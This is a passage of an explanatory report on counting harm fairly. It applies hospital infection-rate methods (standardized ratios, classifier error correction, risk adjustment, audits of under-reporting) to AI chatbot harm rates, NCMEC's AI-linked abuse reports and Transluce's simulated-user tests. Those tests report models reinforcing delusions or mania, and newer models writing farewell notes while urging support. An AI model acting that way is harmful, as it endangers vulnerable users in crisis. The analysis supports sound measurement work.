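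The more sensitive test doesn't necessarily give a more accurate count of infections. Kamboj, Brite and colleagues (2018) explain in *Artificial Differences in Clostridium difficile Infection Rates Associated with Disparity in Testing* that up to 10% of hospital patients carry the bacterium, but only 1% to 2% become ill from it. The genetic test is very good at detecting the bacterium but much worse at identifying the disease, because it cannot distinguish patients who are ill from those who only carry the bacterium. Every unnecessary test therefore risks counting a healthy carrier as a case.

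Hospitals that test more often therefore tend to report more infections. Kamboj and colleagues surveyed 30 hospitals about 2015:

| Type of hospital | Tests per 1,000 patient-days | Infections per 1,000 patient-days |
|---|---|---|
| Community | 14.0 | 0.57 |
| Large academic | 16.3 | 0.88 |
| Cancer center | 33.9 | 1.57 |

Cancer patients may really have more of these infections, but chemotherapy also often causes diarrhea, which leads doctors to test. Kamboj and colleagues suggest that overtesting explains much of the excess, but they could not separate the two causes because they had no clinical details about the patients tested.

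A hospital can also change its ratio by testing less. *Impact of mandatory nucleic acid amplification test (NAAT) testing approval* (McCormick, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) describes a hospital that began to require approval for each genetic test, with the aim of no longer counting carriers as cases. Its SIR fell from 1.03 to 0.77 within 18 months. The ratio alone cannot show whether the hospital achieved that aim or whether it also stopped finding some real infections.

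CDC has tried to improve its adjustment. But in 2018 its advisory committee on infection control, HICPAC, concluded in *Analysis and Recommendations on the NHSN Clostridioides difficile Outcome* that the choice of test still substantially affected many hospitals' ratios. The committee suggested comparing hospitals only with others that use the same test. According to its *SIR Model Explorer*, CDC still includes the test method in its calculations for the 2022 baseline.

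An AI company faces the same problem whenever it improves its detection software. If a new classifier finds twice as many faulty responses, the published harm rate doubles even though the chatbot hasn't changed. A company that expects bad headlines has a reason to keep the old classifier.

### Two classifiers and one rate of harm

Classifier errors distort measured harm rates more when harm is rare. Suppose companies A and B each handle a million conversations, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are true cases. A's classifier catches more of the true cases, and B's gives fewer false alarms.

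| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% |
| Specificity | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| True cases flagged | 900 | 500 |
| False alarms | 999 | 100 |
| Total flagged | 1,899 | 600 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 47% | 83% |
| Flags as a share of conversations | 0.19% | 0.06% |

If both companies publish their flags, A looks three times as harmful as B. They could pay people to read every flagged conversation and discard the false alarms, but A would then report 900 cases and B 500. Reading the flags also doesn't recover the cases a classifier missed.

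The Rogan–Gladen correction, a standard formula in epidemiology, deals with both kinds of error. It starts from the fact that the flagged conversations are a mixture of true cases and false alarms:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The top line of the division subtracts false alarms, and the bottom line scales the result up to allow for missed cases. For the two companies:

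A: (0.001899 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.000899 ÷ 0.899 = 0.001

B: (0.0005999 + 0.9999 − 1) ÷ (0.5 + 0.9999 − 1) = 0.0004999 ÷ 0.4999 = 0.001

Both come to 0.1%, the true rate. So a comparison between two companies can be fair even if one has a worse classifier, as long as both know their classifiers' error rates.

They need to know it very precisely, though. If A believes its specificity is 99.9% when it is really 99.85%, its classifier will flag about 2,400 conversations and the formula will give 0.16%, more than 50% above the true rate of 0.1%. An error of 0.05 percentage points has this large an effect because non-cases outnumber cases by 999 to 1.

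False alarms can also make progress look smaller than it is. If A halved its true cases to 500, it would still have about 1,000 false alarms, so its flags would fall by only 24%. Lin and colleagues note that as a condition becomes rarer, a smaller share of a hospital algorithm's flags is correct.

### Measuring the errors

Each company would have to measure error rates on its own traffic rather than rely on someone else's test, and do so again when its users or products changed. The review *Electronically assisted surveillance systems of healthcare-associated infections* lists 23 studies of software for detecting bloodstream infections, with sensitivity ranging from 32% to 100% and specificity from 37% to 100%. The studies used different software and different hospitals, so the range doesn't show how much one program varies from place to place. Still, a chatbot classifier that works well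 on adults writing in English could easily do worse on teenagers' slang or on other languages.

The simplest way to measure a classifier's sensitivity is to have people read conversations at random and compare their verdicts with the classifier's. If one conversation in 1,000 is a case, they would have to read about 100,000 to find 100 cases. At five minutes per conversation, this would take one person about four years of full-time work. Even with 100 cases, a measured sensitivity of 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

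Reading all the flagged conversations and only a sample of the rest takes less work. But A's classifier missed 100 cases, scattered among about 998,000 unflagged conversations. A reviewer who read 10,000 of those would expect to find one. That result would be consistent with 3 to about 560 missed cases in total, so A's sensitivity could be anywhere from 62% to nearly 100%.

Hospital researchers have the same difficulty. *The accuracy of fully-automated algorithms*, a study at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden, describes a manual check of 5,170 possible catheter infections, of which 51 were real. The researchers extrapolated the results to 181,354 possible infections and estimated the better algorithm's sensitivity at 88% (95% confidence interval 78% to 96%).

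AI companies could use language models to do much of the reading, as Anthropic did in its study of disempowerment. This would make large samples affordable, but someone would also have to measure the model's errors. If the model misses the same veiled hints as the classifier, the two will agree on cases they both got wrong.

An outside body could also run the same software on everyone's records. Switzerland has tried this in the intensive care units of six hospital networks. *First results of a national deployment* reports that its central algorithm had a sensitivity of 86.5% and a specificity of 95.3%, and that 87% of the infections it flagged were real. This works because the algorithm examines positive blood cultures, where true infections are common. A classifier with the same error rates, run on the million conversations above, would flag 865 true cases and about 47,000 harmless conversations.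 A shared classifier for AI would have to be far more specific, and it could still make more mistakes at one company than at another.

### The CyberTipline and Amazon's 1.1 million reports

AI companies already file one kind of harm report in large numbers. US online companies that become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that Congress established. They use its CyberTipline, which has a standard form with a checkbox labeled "Generative AI". In 2025 NCMEC received 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI, up from 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*.

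The misunderstanding began in July 2025, when *The New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon. Its headline was "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* recounts that other news outlets repeated this interpretation for six months. The press release for a US Senate bill cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate. NCMEC's own post about the increase was worded more carefully but did not explain what the reports contained.

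Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, had reason to doubt the interpretation. She and her colleagues had interviewed AI companies and NCMEC and learned that companies ticked the box for quite different reasons. A user might have generated an abusive image, typed a request for one, or uploaded a known image in a prompt. Or the company might have found a known image in the data it was collecting to train a model.

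In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that Amazon's reports were of this last kind. An Amazon spokesperson said that none of them concerned AI-generated material (*Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material*, Bloomberg story carried by The Star). Amazon had compared its training data, almost all of it from outside sources, with a database of known images of real victims, and removed the matches before training. The company said it had deliberately set an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced "a high percentage of false positives". Many of the reports may therefore not have involved abuse material at all.

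Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC the same day, pointing out that at least 78% of the AI-related reports in the first half of 2025 had involved no AI-generated abuse images. She objected that a single checkbox could not distinguish a new AI-made image from an old photograph in a training set, and asked NCMEC to redesign the form and correct the public record. She also blamed Amazon for sending so many unusable reports when a few sentences of explanation would have prevented the confusion.

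NCMEC replied that it was modernizing the system, but that any form depends on what companies choose to enter. Amazon's reports had included neither the file nor its hash, the digital fingerprint used for matching. Amazon said that, because of how it obtained the data, it didn't have the details that would make a report useful to investigators. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false positives only the week before.

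NCMEC has since published a breakdown of the 2025 total:

| What the report concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's submissions, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| Material that other companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users making or possessing AI-generated abuse material | over 7,000 |
| Users trying to make it by uploading a file and writing a prompt | over 30,000 |
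| Users applying AI to an abuse file without a written prompt | over 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as by chat | over 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but its role is unclear | over 133,000 |

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* combines the three middle categories of user behavior into 182,000 reports of offenders who possessed, made or tried to make such material. That is about 12% of the headline total.

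Without Amazon's submissions, NCMEC's categories still add up to at least 330,000 reports, about five times the total for 2024. Pfefferkorn's conclusion in January that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material may therefore go too far. Offenders may have used AI much more, or companies may have become better at finding and labeling such cases, but the counts don't show which.

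The checkbox led to undercounts as well as large overcounts of AI-generated material. Between 2023 and 2025, companies labeled just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000. Judged by the staff's labels, the companies identified at most about 7% of the AI-generated files they submitted.

Amazon's total also shows how a company can look bad because it searched, since a company that never scanned its training data would have had nothing to report. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they too scan training data and had reported suspected material, and Anthropic said that it searches but had reported none from its training data. The matches came from material collected for training, so they don't measure how often Amazon's products generate abusive images. Amazon said in January that it knew of no such instance. NCMEC reports that Amazon's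 submissions improved significantly in early 2026.

Legal duties can change the figures just as abruptly. Reports of child sex trafficking to the CyberTipline rose by 323% in 2025, after a 2024 law required companies to report it. NCMEC attributes the increase partly to the new duty. Reported AI harms would probably jump in a similar way in the first years of any mandatory scheme, and it would be a mistake to read that as a sudden decline in safety.

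### Harm that never reaches the company

Even a perfect classifier can find only harm that appears in the records it scans, so it misses injuries that happen after a chat ends. The Rogan–Gladen correction does not account for these injuries because it adjusts only for errors in classifying the conversations.

A company that relied on users to report harm would miss most of it. Companies sent NCMEC about 21.2 million reports in 2025, while the public sent about 170,000. Only about 5,700 came directly from victims, though that was more than double the 2024 number. A prominent complaint form or a well-publicized lawsuit could also raise the number of complaints without any change in the product.

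AI companies also supply models to other firms, which build products with them. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, lets customers build on a range of AI models. The Star reports that Bedrock automatically checks for known child abuse images and rejects and reports any matches. Software can do this because each known image has a digital fingerprint. There is no such fingerprint for a careless reply to a suicidal user, and recognizing one may require the whole conversation. The firm that runs the app may have that conversation, but the model's developer may not.

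Suppose a developer's own chatbot handles a million conversations with 1,000 faulty responses, and other firms' apps handle another million on the same model with 3,000. The overall rate is 0.2%. If the developer reports only on its own chatbot, it will correctly publish 0.1%. If it divides the 1,000 cases it can see by all two million conversations, it will publish 0.05%, a quarter of the overall rate. A reporting rule would therefore have to limit both the cases and the conversations to products whose records the developer can examine, and require the other firms to report on their own apps.

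## Adjusting for differences between users and products

Even if every company found all of its cases, comparing their harm rates could still be misleading, because companies serve different people. For example, *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) describes OpenAI's estimate of users with signs of psychosis or mania as comparable to Anthropic's rate of severe reality distortion potential. The two figures count different things, and neither company adjusted for who its users are.

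Hospitals faced this problem before AI companies did. A trauma center puts central lines into badly injured people who may need them for weeks, while a hospital that specializes in planned hip replacements uses few lines, mostly in people who are otherwise well. Even if both take equally good care of their lines, the trauma center will have more infections per line-day.

CDC used to publish a separate average rate for each type of unit. CDC's *The NHSN Standardized Infection Ratio (SIR)* (2019) explains that these rates allowed comparisons within one type of unit but gave no overall figure for a hospital, which the SIR provides.

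### How CDC predicts infections

SIR = infections observed ÷ infections predicted

The prediction is the number of infections a hospital would have had at the national rate for units and hospitals like its own. For CLABSIs, CDC fits a negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts, to national data from the baseline year. The prediction for each unit then takes this form:

predicted infections = line-days × e^(a + b₁ + b₂ + …)

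Here *a* is a constant and each *b* is the weight of one characteristic of the unit or hospital. Because the weights are in an exponent, each characteristic multiplies the predicted rate. CDC publishes the weights for the 2022 baseline, which work out as follows:

| Characteristic | Compared with | Predicted rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Medical intensive care unit | Orthopedic ward | 3.1 |
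| General hospital | Surgical, orthopedic or women's hospital | 2.1 |
| Average stay of 5.7 days or more | Under 4.8 days | 1.23 |
| 425 beds or more | Fewer than 138 | 1.18 |
| Major or graduate teaching hospital | Undergraduate or no teaching | 1.10 |
| Intensive care makes up at least 18.9% of beds | A smaller share | 1.08 |

A medical intensive care unit with every characteristic in the left-hand column has a predicted rate of 1.60 per 1,000 line-days. An orthopedic ward in a small general hospital with short stays and no teaching has a predicted rate of 0.30. If each had six infections over 4,000 line-days, the intensive care unit would have a ratio of 0.93 and the ward a ratio of 5.0.

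This model does not account for individual patients' illnesses, because hospital staff record how many patients on a unit have a central line, but not what else is wrong with them. CDC's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the 2022 HAI Rebaseline Project* (2023) gives COVID-19 as an example. Hospitals report whether an infected patient also had COVID-19, but not how many of the other patients did, so CDC cannot adjust for it.

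CDC can adjust better for differences between patients when hospitals submit a record for everyone exposed, as they do for certain operations. Its 2015 model for infections after a hysterectomy used the patient's age, weight, diabetes and general health, along with whether the hospital specialized in cancer. In CDC's worked example, a 32-year-old with diabetes has a 2.0% risk. The risks of all 100 patients in the example add up to 6.75 predicted infections, and 8 occurred, so the ratio of actual to predicted infections is 1.19. For newborns in intensive care, the CLABSI ratio also adjusts for birthweight, according to *Hospital-onset bacteremia in the neonatal intensive care unit*.

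### Resetting the baseline

A ratio of 1.0 matches the average for the baseline year, which may differ from the current average. *Impact of COVID-19 pandemic on central-line–associated bloodstream infections* (Patel, Weiner-Lastinger and colleagues, 2021) reports that the national CLABSI ratio fell by 31% from 2015 to 2019, which put it at about 0.69 on the 2015 baseline. A hospital at 0.85 in 2019 would have looked better than predicted while having nearly a quarter more infections than the national average for similar hospitals.

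CDC deals with this by refitting its models to a more recent year, which moves the national ratio back to about 1.0. A baseline from a year with unusually high infection rates would make hospitals look better in later years. CDC therefore postponed its latest refit when infections rose during the pandemic, and chose 2022 as the new baseline once they had returned or nearly returned to pre-pandemic levels.

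After a baseline reset, a hospital's ratio can jump even though nothing has changed on its wards. CDC's *NHSN 2022 HAI Rebaseline Fact Sheet* (2024) warns against even plotting ratios from two baselines on the same graph. According to CMS's *2022 Baseline Healthcare-Associated Infection Measure Results Now Available in Performance Report* (2026), Medicare will show hospitals their ratios on both the 2015 and 2022 baselines for data through at least 2026.

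### When there are too few infections to judge

CDC withholds a ratio when the predicted number of infections is below one, because the ratio would be too imprecise. A hospital with a prediction of 0.5 would have a ratio of 0 with no infections, 2.0 with one, and 4.0 with two, so its ratio could never be close to 1. If its care were exactly average, it would look perfect about 61% of the time and at least twice as bad as predicted the rest of the time. CDC suggests that such hospitals combine data from a longer period.

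Ratios just above the threshold are also unreliable. In one of CDC's examples, a hospital has 5 CLABSIs in a quarter against a prediction of 2.365. Its ratio is 2.11, but the difference from 1 is not statistically significant. Among 1,000 hospitals with that prediction and average care, about 90 would have 5 or more infections by chance.

Low infection counts are common. Saman and Kavanagh (2013), in *Assessing the Necessity of the Standardized Infection Ratio*, looked at 1,721 hospitals with at least 1,000 central line-days in 2011 and found that nearly 70% had five or fewer CLABSIs. They doubt that the ratio predicts any better than a plain rate per line-day. As evidence that hospitals with sick patients can have few infections, they cite 19 hospitals with between 9,000 and more than 22,000 line-days and at most three CLABSIs, some of them university referral centers and inner-city hospitals.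 These 19 are weak evidence that patient mix doesn't matter, because Saman and Kavanagh chose them for their low counts and chart reviews from around that time found that hospitals often missed cases.

CDC's *Adjusted Ranking Metric (ARM)* describes a newer measure that allows for chance. It pulls each hospital's result toward the average, and pulls harder when the hospital has had less exposure. CDC illustrates this with pairs of hospitals that have the same SIR but 1,000 and 10,000 line-days. A simplified formula, which is not CDC's exact model, shows how it works:

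adjusted ratio = (observed + k) ÷ (predicted + k)

The larger *k* is, the stronger the pull. With *k* set at 2 and one infection predicted per 1,000 line-days, the results are:

| Hospital | Observed | Predicted | SIR | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no infections | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Large, no infections | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Small, many infections | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.67 |
| Large, many infections | 30 | 10 | 3.0 | 2.67 |

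The large hospital with no infections now ranks ahead of the small one, which is fair because its record is much less likely to be due to luck. But a small hospital with dangerous care also looks closer to average than it is. A regulator that ranked AI companies this way would still need to investigate a small companion app with a few alarming cases.

CDC prefers the adjusted measure to the SIR for ranking hospitals. But when it launched the rankings in June 2025, it showed them only to the hospitals, and Medicare did not use them for payment. Medicare's penalty, which depends on ranking hospitals, used SIRs.

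### Two AI companies with different users

The same method would work for AI companies if someone could establish the baselines. For example, the industry-wide rate might be 1 harmful event per 100,000 general conversations and 10 per 100,000 conversations with a companion chatbot.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| General conversations | 90 million | 10 million |
| Companion conversations | 10 million | 90 million |
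| Events observed | 2,850 | 7,280 |
| Events per 100,000 conversations | 2.85 | 7.28 |
| Predicted from general conversations | 900 | 100 |
| Predicted from companion conversations | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Total predicted | 1,900 | 9,100 |
| Observed ÷ predicted | 1.5 | 0.8 |

B's crude harm rate is about two and a half times A's, but after adjustment, A has 50% more events than predicted and B has 20% fewer.

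The ratios of 1.5 for A and 0.8 for B don't establish that B's chatbot is safer, because two companies with the same rates could have these ratios. If both had 2.296 events per 100,000 general conversations and 7.834 per 100,000 companion conversations, A would have 2,067 general and 783 companion events, and B would have 230 and 7,050. The totals would be 2,850 for A and 7,280 for B, as in the table.

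This happens because, in this version, both companies do worse than the baseline in general conversations and better in companion ones. Most of A's conversations are general, so its ratio mainly reflects its results there, while B's mainly reflects its results in companion conversations. The ratios use indirect standardization, which compares each company with what the baseline predicts for its own mix of conversations.

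To compare A and B, an analyst could use direct standardization, which applies both companies' rates to one common mix of conversations. If the mix were half of each kind, both companies would have 5.1 events per 100,000. Each company would have to publish a rate for each kind of conversation, and have enough conversations of both kinds for the rates to be reliable. Someone choosing a companion app would also find the separate rates more useful than any average. CDC's reliability adjustment doesn't make A and B comparable, because it uses the same predicted numbers as the SIR.

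A ratio below 1 also doesn't mean that a product is safe, because the baseline is current industry practice. If every companion app had poor safeguards, a typical one would score 1.0.

### Evidence that the hospital adjustment fell short

Medicare penalizes the worst-scoring quarter of hospitals, so unfair comparisons can cost hospitals money. Rajaram and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2015 that major teaching hospitals, and hospitals with more complex patients, were more likely than others to receive the penalty. One possible explanation is inadequate adjustment, but these hospitals may also have looked harder for infections or provided worse care in the respects that Medicare measures. The penalty score also includes complications other than infections, so the pattern does not directly test the SIR.

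*Treated, hospital-onset Clostridiodes difficile infection*, a study of 265 hospitals, shows how much adjustment can matter. It took the 50 hospitals in the worst quarter by unadjusted rate and ranked them again using a complex risk model. Of the 50, 39 improved their percentile and three got worse. More hospitals could be expected to improve than to get worse, since those at the bottom have little room to fall, but only 19 stayed in the worst quarter, and two moved to the best. If Medicare had penalized the worst quarter by unadjusted rate, most of the 50 would have been penalized only because the rates were not adjusted.

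Patients' other illnesses are an obvious factor to add to the adjustment. *Validation of the chronic disease score-infectious disease (CDS-ID)* found that a score for underlying illness, combined with age, predicted *C. difficile* infection significantly better than age alone. For CLABSIs, CDC even counts a patient with two central lines the same as a patient with one. *Comparison of Rates of Central Line–Associated Bloodstream Infections*, which compares these two groups, argues that a fair measure should account for risks unrelated to how well a hospital prevents infection.

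### Adjusting away the company's own choices

Adjusting for more factors isn't always an improvement, because reporters control some of them. CDC predicts more infections for hospitals with long average stays. This is fair if their patients are sicker, but it also benefits a hospital that keeps patients longer than necessary. Infections also prolong stays. CDC adjusts for teaching status partly because of differences in "healthcare practices" as well as in patients, but infection rates are supposed to reflect differences in practices.

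For AI companies the error could be much larger. Suppose B does 20% better than the baseline in both kinds of conversation, then redesigns its general assistant as a companion to keep people talking. With all 100 million conversations now companion conversations, B's predicted events rise from 9,100 to 10,000 and its actual events from 7,280 to 8,000. The redesign causes 720 more harmful events, but B's ratio of actual to predicted events stays at 0.8.

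Adjusting for age can also hide harm that a company could have prevented. Imagine two chatbots meant only for adults, each with 100 million conversations. The baseline is 1 event per 100,000 conversations for adults and 5 per 100,000 for minors. The first company checks ages carefully, so minors account for 1% of its conversations and it has 1,040 events. The second barely checks, so minors account for 20% and it has 1,800 events. If the model adjusts for age, both companies score exactly 1.0, even though the second could have prevented 760 events by checking ages as carefully as the first.

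A sensible rule is to adjust for characteristics users had before they started using a product, but not for the product's effects on them or for how the company recruits them. A service built for people in crisis will have a high crude harm rate even if it helps most of them, and failing to adjust for their distress would penalize the company for serving them. But if the company measures that distress after months of use, it may be adjusting for harm its own chatbot caused. Distress in a user's first conversations would be a better measure, though it would not show whether the company's advertising targeted lonely people.

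Publishing the crude rate next to the adjusted one would help. In the age example, readers would see immediately from the crude rates, 1.04 and 1.80 per 100,000, that something was different about the second company.

### What companies can know about their users

Every AI company knows which of its products a person is using, and usually the person's language and rough location. It may have a stated age, but teenagers can easily lie about that. It could try to infer age, loneliness or mental illness from the conversations, as Anthropic did when it used a model to look for severe vulnerability. It will seldom know a person's diagnosis, or whether they have friends to turn to.

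The COVID-19 problem applies here too. To adjust for mental illness, a company would need to know how common it is among users who came to no harm, as well as among those who did. Screening every user would attach psychiatric labels to millions of accounts, and those labels could leak or be used to sell things.

Adjustment, though, requires only the share of use in each risk group, which a company can estimate from a random sample without labeling accounts. If 1 in 300 conversations involves a severely vulnerable person, a sample of 90,000 would contain about 300 such conversations, enough to estimate the share to within about 11% of its value. The company could then discard the sample's labels and report only the totals. There is some precedent for sharing data in this form. Axios' *Study* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats for Transluce's evaluation and shared anonymized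 patterns instead of the conversations. Still, the companies' software had to read people's most private conversations to find the patterns, which some users would object to.

Health researchers often have to use cruder information. In *Improved hospital-level risk adjustment for surveillance of healthcare-associated bloodstream infections*, Tong, Clements and colleagues (2009) examined whether the medical services a hospital offers could stand in for how sick its patients are, so that hospitals could be compared without data on every patient. An AI regulator could likewise use the type of product as a stand-in for the type of user, which would need no new personal data. But the company chooses the type of product, so the adjustments that intrude least on users are also the most likely to excuse the company for harm caused by its own choices.

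### Giving every chatbot the same users

Simulation avoids the problem of different users by giving every product the same ones. Transluce's study tested 77 model variants with 157 simulated users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them deliberately difficult cases. Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviors that Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of these behaviors have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while the rest, such as helping with fiction about suicide, are more exploratory.

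The clearest differences were between generations of models. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations. For the newest models, the rate ranged from about 2% to 36%. Every model faced the same simulated users, so differences between users can't explain these gaps. Transluce found almost no cases in which the newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide.

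With such rapid improvement, an AI baseline would go out of date much faster than CDC's 2015 baseline did. These models all came out within just over two years, so a company could soon beat an old baseline without doing anything unusual.

Transluce tested models mostly through the interfaces that software developers use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave it special access to check whether their consumer apps behave differently. Apart from showing banners with crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer, so the developer interface is a reasonable guide to current apps. The older models were no longer in the apps when Transluce tested them, so their scores may not match what people experienced when those models were in use.

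A reply can also be good and bad at once. Axios reports that newer models increasingly urge a user to seek support while still writing the farewell note or the suicide story. Whether such a reply counts as a failure depends on the case definition, even when the conversations are simulated. Different tests can also give different impressions. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots were good at noticing distress but frequently failed to refer people to help. Transluce found that newer models connect people with human support more often than older ones did, which could be true even if they still often fail to do so.

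The study is also too small to measure rare failures. Its 50,000 conversations come to about 650 per model variant, so a model that fails once in 1,000 conversations would have roughly an even chance of showing no failures. The conversations average about 20 messages, whereas some of the most worrying real ones go on for hundreds.

More importantly, a simulated failure rate doesn't account for how many people are exposed. A chatbot that reinforces delusions in 5% of conversations with delusional users is safer per conversation than one that does so in 20%, but if it has ten times as many of those conversations, it will reinforce delusions two and a half times as often. Transluce has released data on how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude, which could help weight the results for those two products, but the other developers' users may differ.

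Simulation, like over-adjustment, also misses harm that results from which users a company admits or seeks out. A company that lets children into an adult product, or markets an AI companion to isolated people, will score no worse for it, because every company is tested with the same simulated users.

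## How reporters lower their numbers without lowering harm, and how audits catch it

Adjusting for differences between users only helps if the reported cases are complete. CDC's original reporting system was confidential, so CDC could assume that infection staff had no reason to distort their results. Hospitals have had a reason since Medicare tied payment to infection rates, and AI companies would have one once their harm rates were published side by side.

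### Fraud, motivated judgment and honest disagreement

A missing case looks the same in the data whether someone hid it, leaned toward a convenient answer or misread the rules.

A reporter who knows that a case meets the definition and leaves it out is committing fraud. There is little public evidence of this in hospitals. In *Dear Helpdesk* (2024), an advice column in Infection Control Today, a reader describes being told to remove an infection that met CDC's criteria. One letter is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

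Motivated judgment can bias counts without anyone lying. In *The Dilemma of Assessment Bias in Infection Control Research*, Lin and Bonten describe an experiment in which people scored rats running a maze. Those who believed they had "maze-bright" rats recorded better performances, although the experimenters had assigned ordinary rats at random. Their hospital example is a campaign against ventilator-associated pneumonia in 112 Michigan intensive care units, where the infection preventionists who counted the pneumonias also reported the counts back to the units as part of the campaign. Lin and Bonten think the results probably exaggerate the campaign's benefit, though it may well have worked. Matthew Niedner, who ran a children's intensive care unit, told The Joint Commission (2011), which accredits hospitals, that once reputation and money depend on the results, "you'll want to omit any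 borderline cases".

Assessors can also disagree in good faith about what counts as an infection. Lin and Bonten cite a study in which two experienced assessors applied the CDC's criteria to the same 50 patients on ventilators, and one found 20 pneumonias while the other found 11.

Penalties can deter fraud, but they don't help someone who has misread a rule. They may also make motivated judgment worse by raising the stakes of every doubtful case.

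### What observers saw in English intensive care units

The best direct evidence on how staff count infections comes from Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2012). They observed 17 intensive care units in England for about 855 hours and conducted 93 interviews there and another 29 by telephone. The units belonged to Matching Michigan, a program that required monthly data on bloodstream infections from central lines and gave every unit the same definitions, based on the CDC's.

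The units nevertheless counted infections differently. They used three systems to collect the data. Physicians usually decided what counted, and they differed in how many blood samples they sent to the laboratory and whether they routinely tested catheter tips. The program also offered two definitions, the looser of which required a single positive sample and a judgment about where the infection had started. The stricter one required matching samples from the line and from elsewhere in the body, which many laboratories weren't equipped to analyze.

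Units even disagreed about which patients to count. *What counts?* (Dixon-Woods, 2013) reports that some left out patients who had a line for only a few hours after heart surgery, because their risk was low. Others left out unusual patients, such as those with several lines after complex surgery. Leaving out the first group would tend to raise a unit's infection rate, while leaving out the second would tend to lower it, so the units don't seem to have shared a strategy.

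Dixon-Woods and colleagues concluded that the variation was "largely artless rather than artful", with little or no gaming. Dixon-Woods argued that rankings and financial penalties were probably inappropriate unless hospitals produced their data in the same way. *Lining Up* (2013), a summary by the Health Foundation, the charity that funded the research, also urged caution about attaching penalties to such figures.

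This is good evidence that large differences can arise without deceit. It is weaker evidence that deceit is rare in the United States, because Medicare's penalties did not apply to these units and staff may have behaved better with a researcher present.

### Overruling the people who count

In some US hospitals, infection staff identify a case and then a doctor or a committee decides whether to report it. *Public Reporting of Health Care–Associated Surveillance Data* (Talbot, Bratzler and colleagues, 2013) sets out the objections to this practice from HICPAC, CDC's advisory committee on infection control. In one example, a patient who has had a central line for six days develops a fever. The same skin bacterium grows in two separate blood cultures, and nobody finds another source. This meets the definition of a central line-associated bloodstream infection (CLABSI), but a clinician might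 veto it by calling the cultures contaminated, even if doctors had treated the patient with antibiotics.

This practice is common. Talbot and colleagues cite a survey of infectious disease specialists in which 70% of infection control programs used clinical judgment this way for CLABSIs, through either a veto or a consensus panel. The figure does not show how many cases these programs removed or how many of those removals were self-serving.

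The doctors may be right about the patient. Ellsworth, Ostrosky and colleagues (2025), in *National Healthcare Safety Network… we need to talk…*, complain that CDC's rules increasingly attribute infections with other causes to central lines. But a panel that reviews only the cases that meet the definition can remove infections from the count, not add those the definition missed. In the study by Kim and colleagues, physicians rejected 13 of the 63 infections that met CDC's definition and identified 20 others that it had missed. A veto panel of the same physicians would have removed the 13 without ever reviewing the 20. The hospital would have reported 50 infections, which is a fifth fewer than the rules required and further from the physicians' own count of 70.

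### Ordering fewer cultures

Counting a CLABSI requires a laboratory result, so an infection isn't counted if nobody orders the test. CDC and CMS received reports that some hospitals discouraged clinicians from ordering tests that good practice called for. A hospital can instead treat the patient with broad-spectrum antibiotics and never learn whether there was an infection to report. *Diagnostic stewardship to improve patient outcomes and healthcare-associated infection (HAI) metrics* (Singh, Claeys and colleagues, 2024) lists subtler ways to avoid counting urinary infections, such as delaying the test until the catheter has been out for 48 hours or until antibiotics have made a positive culture less likely.

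There is no reliable estimate of how common this is. Singh and colleagues cite interview-based studies that raise these concerns about urine cultures, but call the equivalent practices for blood cultures mostly theoretical. In *Venous Access*, Iorga, Velezis and colleagues (2023) assert that blood cultures "fell precipitously" among patients with central lines once penalties began, but they give no figures and only one citation. Testing more doesn't always raise the published rate. *Nudge to better care* followed 90 German intensive care units that doubled their blood cultures between 2006 and 2015, while their median CLABSI rate fell from 0.8 to 0.2 per 1,000 line-days.

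Ordering fewer cultures can also improve care, because a contaminated blood sample can lead to unnecessary antibiotics as well as a false CLABSI. Singh and colleagues describe a project in 14 children's intensive care units that gave doctors guidance on when to order a culture. Blood cultures fell by 33%, broad-spectrum antibiotic use by 13% and CLABSIs by 36%, and the researchers found no harm to patients. Some of the CLABSIs that disappeared were probably never real infections, so part of the drop probably corrected an earlier overcount. The effect varies. *Diagnostic Stewardship to Optimize Blood Culture in a Pediatric Cardiac Intensive Care* reports that cultures fell by 26%, while CLABSIs went from 1.7 to 1.3 per 1,000 line-days, a change that could easily be due to chance.

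Auditors therefore can't tell good practice from evasion by the number of cultures alone. Antibiotic use is more informative. A hospital that skips necessary cultures and treats patients without the results should use more broad-spectrum drugs, but the 14 units used fewer. Deaths from sepsis, the body's life-threatening response to infection, would be another useful check.

### Testing patients as they arrive

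Hospitals can also lower their numbers by testing too much. CDC and CMS describe reports of hospitals that took urine cultures from newly admitted patients with no symptoms. When a culture was positive and the patient fell ill many days later, the hospital used the old result to claim the infection had been present on admission.

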